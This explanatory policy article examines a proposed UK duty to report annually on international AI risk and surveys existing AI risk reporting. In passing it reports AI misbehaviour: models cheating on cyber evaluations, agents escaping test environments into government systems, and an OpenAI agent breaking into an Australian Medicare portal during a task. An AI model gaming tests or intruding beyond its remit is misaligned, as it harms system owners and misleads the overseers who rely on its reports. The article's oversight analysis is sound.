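# Annual Government Reports on International AI Risk: What They Should Contain and What They May Withhold

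## What is an annual government report on international AI risk?

In an annual government report on international AI risk, a minister sets out the dangers from artificial intelligence that cross national borders and what the government has done about them. The minister publishes the report but may withhold material that would do harm if published. Governments already issue speeches, strategies and technical papers about AI when they choose to. A minister must publish a statutory report every year, even when the year has gone badly.

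The most detailed design to date is clause 35 of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill ("the Bill"), which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament in September 2026. The clause would require the Home Secretary to give Parliament an "annual international report" on AI risks, diplomacy and contingency planning. The Bill's proposed ban on superintelligent AI has drawn most of the attention.

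### How a minister reports to Parliament

Laying a document before Parliament means formally presenting it to the Commons and the Lords, which makes it public. MPs and peers can then question ministers about it. Laying it does not by itself require either House to debate it or vote on it, so much of a report's effect depends on whether someone follows it up.

Each report covers twelve months. In the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft by the campaign group ControlAI, the first reporting period begins on the day the Act passes. The draft sets no deadline for laying the report after the period ends, a gap that would let a minister hold one year's report until late in the next without breaking any express time limit. The Act would also come into force only three months after Royal Assent (the monarch's formal approval, which turns a bill into law), so its duties would not bind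 anyone for the first quarter of the first reporting period.

Governments cannot publish everything they know about AI programmes abroad, so the minister withholds part of the report, called a restricted annex, and shows it only to approved readers. US statutes call this a classified annex. In Britain, the obvious readers outside government are the members of the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (ISC), MPs and peers who oversee the intelligence agencies and may read secret material. ControlAI's draft gives the ISC the government's full contingency plans but does not name the committee, or anyone else in Parliament, as a reader of the annex.

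### Where the Bill came from

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation that warns of an "extinction risk" from superintelligent AI, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped ControlAI draft its bill, according to the group's project page, *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

Sobel, the MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced the Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule. This rule lets a backbench MP speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new law, and another MP may then speak briefly against it. Such bills are often a chance to air an opinion "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed", according to UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (under the Ten Minute Rule)*. Private members' bills of all kinds, meaning those from MPs or peers outside the government, rarely become law because the government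 controls most of the parliamentary timetable.

MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) records that ControlAI had made its proposed law public by the day before. The text before Parliament is a separate document, and its wording may differ from the group's draft. ControlAI's PDF appears to be a working version. For instance, clause 34 refers the reader to clause 36 for the meaning of "reporting period", which is in clause 35. The definition of superintelligence seems to have survived almost intact. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), a legal commentary on the Bill after its introduction, quotes that definition with "capability" where the PDF has "capabilities". This doesn't show whether clause 35 changed, so anyone relying on its exact words should take them from Parliament's print.

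### What the Bill would ban

ControlAI's draft defines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) system as an AI system that can cause serious damage to UK security because it is able to neutralise, displace, get round, subvert or disable the authorities that protect the country. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Intelligence as such is not a criterion. A program that outdid every living mathematician would not be an ASI system if it posed no threat to those bodies, but a much narrower system that could defeat the police or the army might be.

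Since no one can wait for such a system to appear before acting, the draft also covers "ASI precursors", the things that bring one closer:

- A **precursor resource** is a measurable input, essential to a process that materially contributes to building an ASI system. The Home Secretary must list compute, the specialised computing capacity used to train and run AI, and may add others.
- A **precursor skill** is a capability whose growth suggests that an ASI system is near. The draft names four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. The AI system must have the skill "independently", which covers cases where a human is involved only in name or merely carries out the system's directions.
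- A **precursor accelerant** is a scientific or technical goal that would make ASI systems significantly more likely or more feasible. The one the draft names is automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training other AI systems.

The rules get stricter down the list. Suppliers of compute would have to keep records of their customers and send returns to the government. Developers would have to take precautions against improving the four skills. Intentional work on an accelerant would be a crime in itself, with the same maximum penalties as building an ASI system. An individual could face life imprisonment, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Developing an ASI system would be an offence if done either intentionally or recklessly.

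A person who works wholly outside the United Kingdom commits no offence under the draft Bill, however dangerous the work. OpenAI and Anthropic, the frontier AI companies at the centre of the recent alarm, are American, so the Bill's criminal law would not cover much of what its supporters fear. The draft therefore has a separate part on international coordination, which includes clause 35.

### What clause 35 asks for

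Four things must go into every annual international report:

1. An assessment of international risks from ASI systems and their precursors. It must cover the worldwide production, transfer and use of compute and other listed resources; the supply chains behind them; precursor skills, including combinations of capabilities that together approach a dangerous level; accelerants; enforcement and evasion across borders; and the risks from states and from other actors.
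2. A summary of diplomatic activity. Clause 33 would have the Home Secretary convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on these risks in each half of the year, and engage with other governments, above all the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States).
3. A summary of steps towards a treaty. Clause 32 obliges the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition of ASI systems, with verification and inspection.
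4. A summary of any changes to the government's preparedness plans, with reasons. These are the contingency plans that clause 34 requires for three situations: a precursor skill nears a dangerous level, somebody at home or abroad looks likely to build an ASI system, or such a system already exists.

The first report must also give the government's negotiating objectives for the treaty and assess the international forums where it might pursue one. The optional restricted annex may hold material whose release would harm national security, international relations or the fight against serious crime. The Home Secretary may share information from the report or the annex with other governments and international bodies if this would materially reduce the risk, subject to safeguards on onward disclosure.

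Only the first item requires an assessment, meaning a judgement that later events could prove wrong. The others require summaries of what ministers did, so a Home Secretary could satisfy them by listing twelve months of meetings without saying whether any had reduced the danger.

### The argument over the Bill

ControlAI presents the Bill as a first step, with Britain prohibiting superintelligence at home and then leading negotiations for an international agreement. More than 70 MPs and peers made the same case in a letter of 11 September to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the Bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue a treaty. The signatories included fifteen former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Sobel,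 writing for PoliticsHome, argued that every delay to international talks makes it more likely that people will be unable to control AI. A guest commentary published by the defence think tank RUSI adds a reason to expect other countries to follow: no state gains if anyone, itself included, builds a technology that nobody can control. That may be right about the finished system, but the argument is weaker for the earlier stages of development, when a state can gain a good deal from being ahead.

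The government immediately refused to support the Bill, saying it was not the "right approach". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was exploring narrower measures aimed at national security risks. The policy ministers prefer is a better guide to their thinking than the phrase "right approach". In LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson, speaking about AI risk in general rather than the Bill, promised to keep testing the most advanced models and to base policy on evidence.

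By the end of November Burnham had moved some way towards the campaigners' account of the danger, but he had not proposed their remedy, a prohibition. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a tipping point. This is close to what the Bill calls an accelerant. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists his proposals: international agreement on four "guardrails", a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety under the G20 presidency, and a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

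The Bill's second reading, the first chance for MPs to debate its principles at length, was scheduled for 13 November 2026, but the debate probably didn't happen. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced a debate still to come, led by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake. That headline would make little sense if the Commons had just debated Sobel's Bill that Friday, though a headline is weak evidence and doesn't show what did happen on the day. When a private member's bill is low on the list, an MP usually calls out "Object" as the clerk reads its title, and the bill is put off to a later date. Westminster Brief, which reproduces the official record, shows this happening to a series of bills in July 2025, all put off to the same Friday in September.

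### The American ban bill

A similar proposal is before the US Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Its definition of superintelligence differs from the British one. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, it covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system could therefore qualify because of its capability as well as its danger. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules and a review process in place. The pause would apply to systems whose training took more than 10^25 computing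 operations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison.

The published summaries do not suggest that the Sanders-Casar bill contains anything like clause 35. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a direction to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls, which resembles clauses 32 and 33 of the British draft. Neither that summary nor the other three mentions a yearly report to Congress on the progress of these efforts. Short summaries often omit reporting requirements, so only the bill's full text can show whether it includes one. Both versions, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee after the November midterm elections.

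### A report without a ban

The report in the British Bill can easily be separated from the offences, because the offences are in Parts 2, 3 and 4 of ControlAI's draft and the report is in Part 5. A legislator who wanted only the report could keep clause 35 and the definitions it relies on, with three changes. The passages on "prohibited" accelerants and on cross-border enforcement would need rewording because they assume that offences exist. The item on treaty negotiations would have to refer to the agreement the government is actually seeking, currently the Manchester Compact. The preparedness plans would lose their provisions on the Bill's enforcement powers but could keep those on the armed forces, the police, the continuity of government and public communication.

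There is political support for an annual report. In October 2025, almost a year before the Bill, a peer asked in a written question whether the government had assessed what superintelligent AI might do to national security. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that there was considerable uncertainty but that the possibility of such systems "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A duty to report each year would give Parliament the assessment itself, without a peer having to ask. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wants a treaty for the safe development of superintelligence but says he does not want a ban on innovation. A record of how negotiations were going would be as useful to him as to Sobel. One of Burnham's guardrails is that governments and the public should be told about the risks. He wants this openness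 from developers, and an annual report would add what the government knows.

Each camp also has a reason to hesitate. Supporters of a ban may fear that ministers will offer a report instead of action, and a government that dislikes the Bill would find clause 35 by far the easiest part to concede. Opponents may object to the vocabulary, because a government that calls compute a "precursor" of superintelligence accepts much of ControlAI's argument before the assessment has begun. That objection is easy to answer, since the subjects on clause 35's list do not depend on the label. A minister can report on the world's stock of AI chips, the cyberattack skills of new models and how far AI research has been automated, and leave open whether any of it leads to superintelligence.

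## What do governments already report about AI risk?

Governments already tell the public a fair amount about what advanced AI can do and how it might go wrong. No British law requires this. Some US laws do require reporting, but they cover either threats of every kind or incidents reported in a single state. Almost all of this material is about risk. Governments publish much less about what they have done diplomatically, and even less about how they would handle an emergency.

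### Britain's test results

The main British publication is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI systems. The report summarizes two years of work on more than 30 systems. The tests covered cyberattack, chemistry and biology, the ability to work without supervision, and the safeguards companies build into their models. AISI also studied effects on users, such as persuasion and emotional dependence.

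The most useful results compare a model with a person. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Experts with doctorates scored 38% on them, and by 2025 the best models had beaten that score by up to 60%. In another study, people with no scientific background tried to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one as those with only the internet. AISI also tested models on simplified versions of the tasks involved in copying themselves onto other computers. Their success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though AISI had no evidence of a model attempting to copy itself unprompted.

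These subjects overlap heavily with the Bill's "precursor skills", covering computer intrusion, manipulation and biological weapons in some form. Making money is less clearly covered. The closest finding in AISI's executive summary is that people increasingly trust AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf) to transfer assets, which doesn't show whether the agents could make money for themselves.

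The report has a large gap as an account of international risk. It gives the best score at each date but not who achieved it, because AISI wanted to show trends and chose not to compare particular models or developers. The omission hardly matters to someone who wants to know how fast the technology is moving, but it is serious for a Home Secretary, who would respond differently to the same skill in a Californian company and in a hostile state's laboratory. AISI does give one figure that bears on how capabilities spread. According to outside data, open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best proprietary ones by four to eight months, so a great many people may be able to do within a year what a closely guarded model can do today.

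AISI withheld the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. Its findings also reach AI companies, national security partners and foreign governments through its daily work, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Some of these recipients probably learn things that MPs do not, but there is no formal annex specifying who sees what.

No statute requires AISI to publish a second edition. When the first came out, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said the report was "becoming a regular publication" but gave no interval. At the end of November 2026, the banner on AISI's website still directed visitors to "the Frontier AI Trends Report", with no edition number, which weakly suggests that the second had not yet appeared.

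An annual report on AI risk can go out of date before the next one appears. By February 2026, AISI had found that AI's cyber skills were growing faster than it had estimated in December, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By November, a Commons committee had described AI agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

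AISI's gravest published judgement is in a four-page letter, the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute's directors signed it on 29 November, and the government published it the next day. The letter's official listing (AI Security Institute, 2026) includes no annex and no commitment to another letter next year.

Burnham read out AISI's conclusion to the Liaison Committee. AISI believed, though it was highly uncertain, that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The directors also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

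The directors worry about AI companies using AI to build the next generation of AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains the mechanism. AI agents already write code, repair research systems and run experiments, while people set the priorities and judge the results. More capable AI can do more of this research, which in turn produces more capable AI. If this loop ran without any human involvement, it would be what researchers call recursive self-improvement. The directors thought this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months".

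Much of the evidence for this comes from the companies themselves. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, gave a detailed account of the letter's figures:

- At Anthropic, AI models did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision. In February the share had been below 1%. More than 90% of the company's research now involves AI substantially, but Anthropic had not recorded any process for developing a new model that ran entirely on its own.
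- At OpenAI, the average researcher directs agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day. At the start of the year it was about half a day.
- In September the work of OpenAI's agents, priced at the company's rates for outside customers, would have cost about twice what it paid its researchers, leaving out shares.

The OpenAI figures measure effort. Six days of agent work on a useless experiment add as much to the total as six days that lead to a discovery, so progress may have risen far less than the twelvefold rise in agent work. The Anthropic figure is closer to what a government wants to know, but it depends on someone's opinion of who did most of the work.

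The directors' case does not depend on full automation. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and missed mistakes may affect later models. Outsiders might be slow to notice because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that, according to the letter, signs of recursive self-improvement may become available only once it has begun. If that is right, a year is a long time between reports.

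However, the directors acknowledged, as Inc. Russia also reported, that they did not know when development would speed up or by how much. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow it, as could the models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. The directors also conceded that many of their numbers came from the developers' internal assessments.

AISI could do little about that last problem, because it sees only what companies agree to show it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including no statutory powers to get access to models, no independent verification of safety claims and no mandatory incident reporting. Clause 35 would not change this, because it would require the government to report without giving it the power to obtain information. Other parts of the Bill, such as the returns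 from compute suppliers, would help, but a government that adopted only the reporting duty would be working from much the same evidence as AISI had in November.

The letter is the closest thing Britain has to the assessment of "accelerants" called for in the Bill. It gives a judgement, the level of confidence in it, and reasons it might be wrong. But the letter became public because Burnham asked AISI to publish it, on the day he called for the Manchester Compact, according to 10 Downing Street, and it supported his argument. A prime minister who had just told Parliament that the risks were under control would have had good reason to withhold the same letter, and nobody could have forced him to publish it.

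### International scientific reports

Governments back the broadest accounts of AI risk, but independent scientists write them. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produced the second International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The series grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. A full edition has come out about once a year so far, with shorter updates in between, but no treaty or statute requires the next one.

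The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider harm to society. According to the report, experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and current systems show early signs of the relevant behaviour but are not very good at it. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. It makes no policy recommendations.

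The report is based on scientific evidence and is independent of any single government, which makes it more credible on the state of the technology than any one minister would be. But it is a poor guide to what a particular state is building in secret, because it is written without access to intelligence reports. A panel with nominees from so many governments would also probably struggle to agree on a paragraph accusing one of them.

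In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Its founding resolution requires one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments that the resolution scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. This yearly duty and named audience give the panel a firmer mandate than the International AI Safety Report has. But the resolution limits the panel to non-military matters, so it does not cover the danger from other states, one of the main things that clause 35 would have a minister assess.

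### What American law requires

US intelligence agencies have the strongest annual reporting duty described here. By law, the Director of National Intelligence must give Congress an unclassified assessment of worldwide threats every year, with a classified annex if needed. Senior intelligence officials usually testify on the published version, the Annual Threat Assessment, in an open hearing. The assessment covers AI alongside terrorism, drug trafficking, nuclear weapons and many other threats. In the 2025 edition, the agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to overtake the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. AISI's work lacks such judgements about a named state's intentions. But the assessment treats AI mainly as something rivals may use against America, and contains little about whether anyone can control the technology.

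In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden ordered a report that would have dealt with the technology itself. The US AI Safety Institute, AISI's American counterpart, was to report to the President at least once a year, through the national security adviser. It had to summarise its safety tests of frontier models, say whether it had thought any fixes necessary and how well they worked, and judge whether its own testing methods were adequate, which few reporting duties require of an agency.

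Probably no one still follows the order. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum, and told officials to review what the government had done under it. The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The yearly report was to go to the President and not to Congress, so it could lapse without anyone outside the White House noticing. Clause 35 avoids this weakness by sending its report to Parliament, where MPs can see if it fails to arrive.

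The *China AI Power Report Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Jon Husted and Democrat Mark Warner, would require a much more detailed report on one country, China. The Secretaries of Commerce and State would report to seven congressional committees within 180 days of enactment and then annually for three years. They would consult the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the White House science office. The report would be unclassified, with an optional classified annex, and the committees would be briefed within 90 days of receiving it.

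The bill sets out the report's contents in sixteen detailed items. The Secretaries would have to report China's production of AI chips, the share of each factory's chips that work, the origin of the machines that make them, and the computing power of the five best-equipped Chinese organisations. They would assess how good China's leading models are at cyberattack, biology and speeding up AI research, and compare them with American ones. Two items are especially relevant to clause 35. For one, the Secretaries would estimate how many controlled American chips had reached China despite export controls, by what routes, and how much of the country's computing power those chips supplied. For the other, they would judge whether the controls were working, identify loopholes and recommend changes.

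A minister could not answer those two questions with a list of meetings. The bill would require the executive to quantify evasion and then judge its own policy against that figure, which is more demanding than anything in clause 35 except the risk assessment. But the bill is so detailed, covering even the sensors and batteries in humanoid robots, that officials may have little time left to say which items matter. It would also give Congress little information about dangers that arise in America. The Secretaries would have to report what China is doing to prevent loss of control over autonomous AI, but not what their own country is doing.

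### Incident summaries and treaty reports

California will soon publish a yearly summary of AI safety incidents. Its law SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. From January 2027, the office must send the Governor and the legislature an annual summary of these reports, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from whistleblowers.

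Both summaries will be anonymous and aggregated. They must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the law provides no annex for the omitted material. Very few companies build frontier models, so officials may have to remove most of what others could learn from an accident to hide which company had it. Even so, the summaries can provide a count of real incidents, which neither AISI's tests nor the scientific panels can supply.

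The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain signed in September 2024, creates the only duty described here for governments to report to each other. Article 24 requires each party to report to the others within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the treaty to public bodies and private companies. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. A country could therefore comply with Article 24 without mentioning the risks in clause 35.

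### The reports side by side

| Report | Written by | Goes to | Required by law? | How often | Covers | Secret version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Trends Report | AISI | The public | No | "Regular"; first edition December 2025 | Results of tests on more than 30 AI systems | No formal annex; details of high-risk tests withheld |
| Letter of 29 November 2026 | AISI's directors | The Prime Minister, who had it published | No | Once | AI that builds AI, and the limits of safety methods | None listed |
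| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts | Governments and the public | No | About once a year so far | Capabilities, risks and ways to manage them | No |
| UN scientific panel's report | 40 experts | The Global Dialogue on AI Governance | By UN resolution | Yearly | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, outside the military | No |
| Annual Threat Assessment | US intelligence agencies | Congress | Yes | Yearly | Threats of all kinds to the United States | Classified annex allowed |
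| Report under the 2024 US memorandum | US AI Safety Institute, since renamed | The President | By presidential order; present force doubtful | At least yearly | Safety tests, fixes and the quality of the methods | No public version required |
| China AI Power report | Secretaries of Commerce and State | Seven congressional committees | Only if the bill passes | Yearly, for a limited term | China's chips, models, funding and evasion of export controls | Classified annex allowed |
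| SB 53 incident summary | California's Office of Emergency Services | Governor and legislature | Yes | Yearly from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, made anonymous | No; sensitive material left out |
| Article 24 report | Each party to the convention | The other parties | By treaty, once a country has joined | Within two years, then periodically | How the party applies the treaty | No; national security exempt |

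### What clause 35 would add

None of these reports has to be sent to the British Parliament. MPs can read what AISI publishes, like anyone else, but nobody has to answer for it in the House of Commons.

Much of the risk assessment in clause 35 already exists in pieces. AISI measures most of the precursor skills, though largely one field at a time, while the Bill also covers skills in combination. The November letter deals with accelerants. American intelligence agencies publish a yearly judgement of the threat from other states, written for American purposes. Compute is the weakest part, because no British report in the table tracks the world's stock of AI chips, their supply chains or the trade that evades controls, and the American bill that would do so covers only China. The Home Office would have to build that part of the report almost from scratch or get it from an ally.

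None of these reports covers a government's own diplomacy on AI risk. The China AI Power report would contain a section on China's efforts to shape global technical standards, but the Secretaries would only have to identify "opportunities" for the United States, not report what American diplomats had done with them. Article 24 reports cover what a government does at home, and the scientific panels are designed to stay out of negotiations.

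The public learns about British AI diplomacy mostly from announcements. For example, in a statement on the Prime Minister's evidence to the Liaison Committee, 10 Downing Street promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and that other countries could draw on AISI's expertise. No existing reporting requirement obliges a minister to tell Parliament a year later which countries have taken up the offer, which have refused to discuss a compact and why, or what steps have been taken towards a treaty.

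Governments also don't report changes to their contingency plans. The UK government wrote in its factsheet that it was preparing for "rapid transformative impacts" of AI on society and national security. It listed testing, work with developers, coordination with security agencies, research funding, flexible regulation and international leadership. These actions are meant to make an emergency less likely or to detect it sooner, and none covers how the government would respond to one, such as who would take charge if an AI system disabled a government network and kept spreading.

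The government has come closest to reporting on its contingency plans after a real attack. When hackers, apparently with the help of AI tools, forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline in November 2026, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation, a review of the lessons for the rest of government and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. 10 Downing Street also promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December. Governments change their contingency plans through reviews like these. But these reviews cover only cyberattacks and began only after the attack, and no law requires ministers to tell Parliament what they changed as a result.

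## What should the risk assessment cover, and how should it state its findings?

Clause 35 lists six subjects for the risk assessment but doesn't require any figures. A Home Secretary could comply by describing each subject in words like "growing" and "significant", and a year later nobody could tell whether the danger had risen or whether the minister had been right. Each subject therefore needs at least one indicator that officials can measure in the same way every year, and the assessment should state who holds the data.

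British officials could supply some of these figures today, mostly those on what AI systems can do. Where no reliable figure exists, the minister should leave the entry blank. MPs who see the same blank two years in a row can ask what the government has done to fill it.

### Computing power

The obvious indicator for the first subject, precursor resources, is the world's total AI computing capacity, broken down by owner and country. AI chips vary greatly in speed, so analysts usually convert them into a common unit, such as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The breakdown matters because training a frontier model takes a great many chips working together, so a million chips scattered across universities are less of a concern than a million controlled by one company.

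ControlAI's draft would give the Home Secretary some of the information that chip designers have about their sales and cloud companies have about their customers. Each designated supplier would report its total capacity, the share going to every customer above a set size, and any material change since its last return. The government could use these returns only to investigate offences or carry out its functions under the Act. Those functions include writing the annual international report, so ministers could probably publish totals from the returns.

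The duty applies only to suppliers of compute in the United Kingdom, so the main gap is information about the rest of the world. Officials would have to get it from allies or make estimates from company accounts, chip shipments, electricity use and satellite images. Because there is no British figure for 2026 to build on, the first report would probably have to give an estimate with a wide range.

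### Supply chains

A good indicator for supply chains is the largest supplier's share of each stage of production. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. This concentration makes the trade easier to control, but it also means that a war or an earthquake in Taiwan could disrupt AI development everywhere.

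Manufacturers and customs authorities hold most of the data, but their records have two large gaps. China has strong reasons to hide its progress in replacing foreign machines, so published figures may greatly understate it. Customs records also miss rented computing power, since a company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent the same chip in a data centre abroad and use it remotely. The Bill's wording covers "service providers" as well as supply chains, so ministers would have to report on rentals too.

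### Dangerous skills

AISI can already measure precursor skills better than it can measure the other subjects. The Bill also covers skills that combine, and AISI's closest measure of this is its "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model must complete a long series of steps. In May 2026 AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. But all those steps belong to one field. A test across fields might check whether a single system could earn money, use it to rent servers and persuade a stranger to collect a package.

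The main gap is access to the models, which AISI gets only by agreement. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AISI said in a letter published in September that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later announced that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

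The minister should list the leading models that AISI tested during the year and those it could not test. Otherwise, if scores stayed flat, readers could not tell whether progress had slowed or AISI had lost access to the best systems.

Test scores can overstate what a model can do. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for an attack it couldn't have carried out, so published scores should come with an explanation of how the testers dealt with cheating.

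### AI that speeds up AI research

Under the Bill's unusually exact test for automated AI research, an AI system acts with "material autonomy" if it decides or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person specified or approved them before each material stage. The indicator that best fits this wording is the share of research stages that went ahead without a person's prior approval, which only the companies have the records to calculate. The 26% of research tasks that Anthropic's models led in August 2026 is a different measure. People supervised that work, so much of it might not count under the Bill's test.

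Another possible indicator is how fast a company's models improve. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, studied Anthropic with extensive access and found that, as of October 2026, the company was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, sets out this finding and the objections to it. Anthropic had redacted much of the data in the public version of the study. Some sceptics also pointed out that the company's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

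The second objection affects the choice of indicator. If a company doubles its pace while more than doubling its computing power, the extra hardware may explain the whole gain. The report would need to show both figures, and even then it would be hard to separate the contribution of AI researchers from that of more chips. For a government, the redactions are the larger problem. A minister could put the full data in a restricted annex, but only if the company had handed it over. Anthropic publicly told investors, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

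### Enforcement and evasion across borders

The best indicator of evasion is the number of controlled AI chips that reach forbidden buyers each year. Exporters, customs services and the US Department of Commerce each have some of the relevant data. Britain's existing AI reports give no such figure for 2026. Seizures would be simpler to count but could easily mislead, because a doubling may mean that smuggling has grown or that customs officers have got better at finding it.

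Enforcement also depends on whether a government finds out in time that an AI system abroad has done damage at home. Officials can measure the delay in days, from the incident to when the government hears of it. In the best-documented case of 2026, the delay was 83 days.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, an AI agent was researching Australian medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

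The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

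The government learned of it slowly:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
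| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The Australian public hears about it | 97 |

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between finding the breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts". That explanation covers at most 29 days. For the 54 days before that, neither the company nor the government appears to have known about the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

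If Australia had published an annual report for the year to 31 August, its minister could truthfully have written that the government knew of no such breach. OpenAI found the incident only because it went back through its logs after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A less careful company, or one with more to hide, might never have looked. Any government's list of AI incidents therefore consists largely of those that companies have noticed and decided to disclose.

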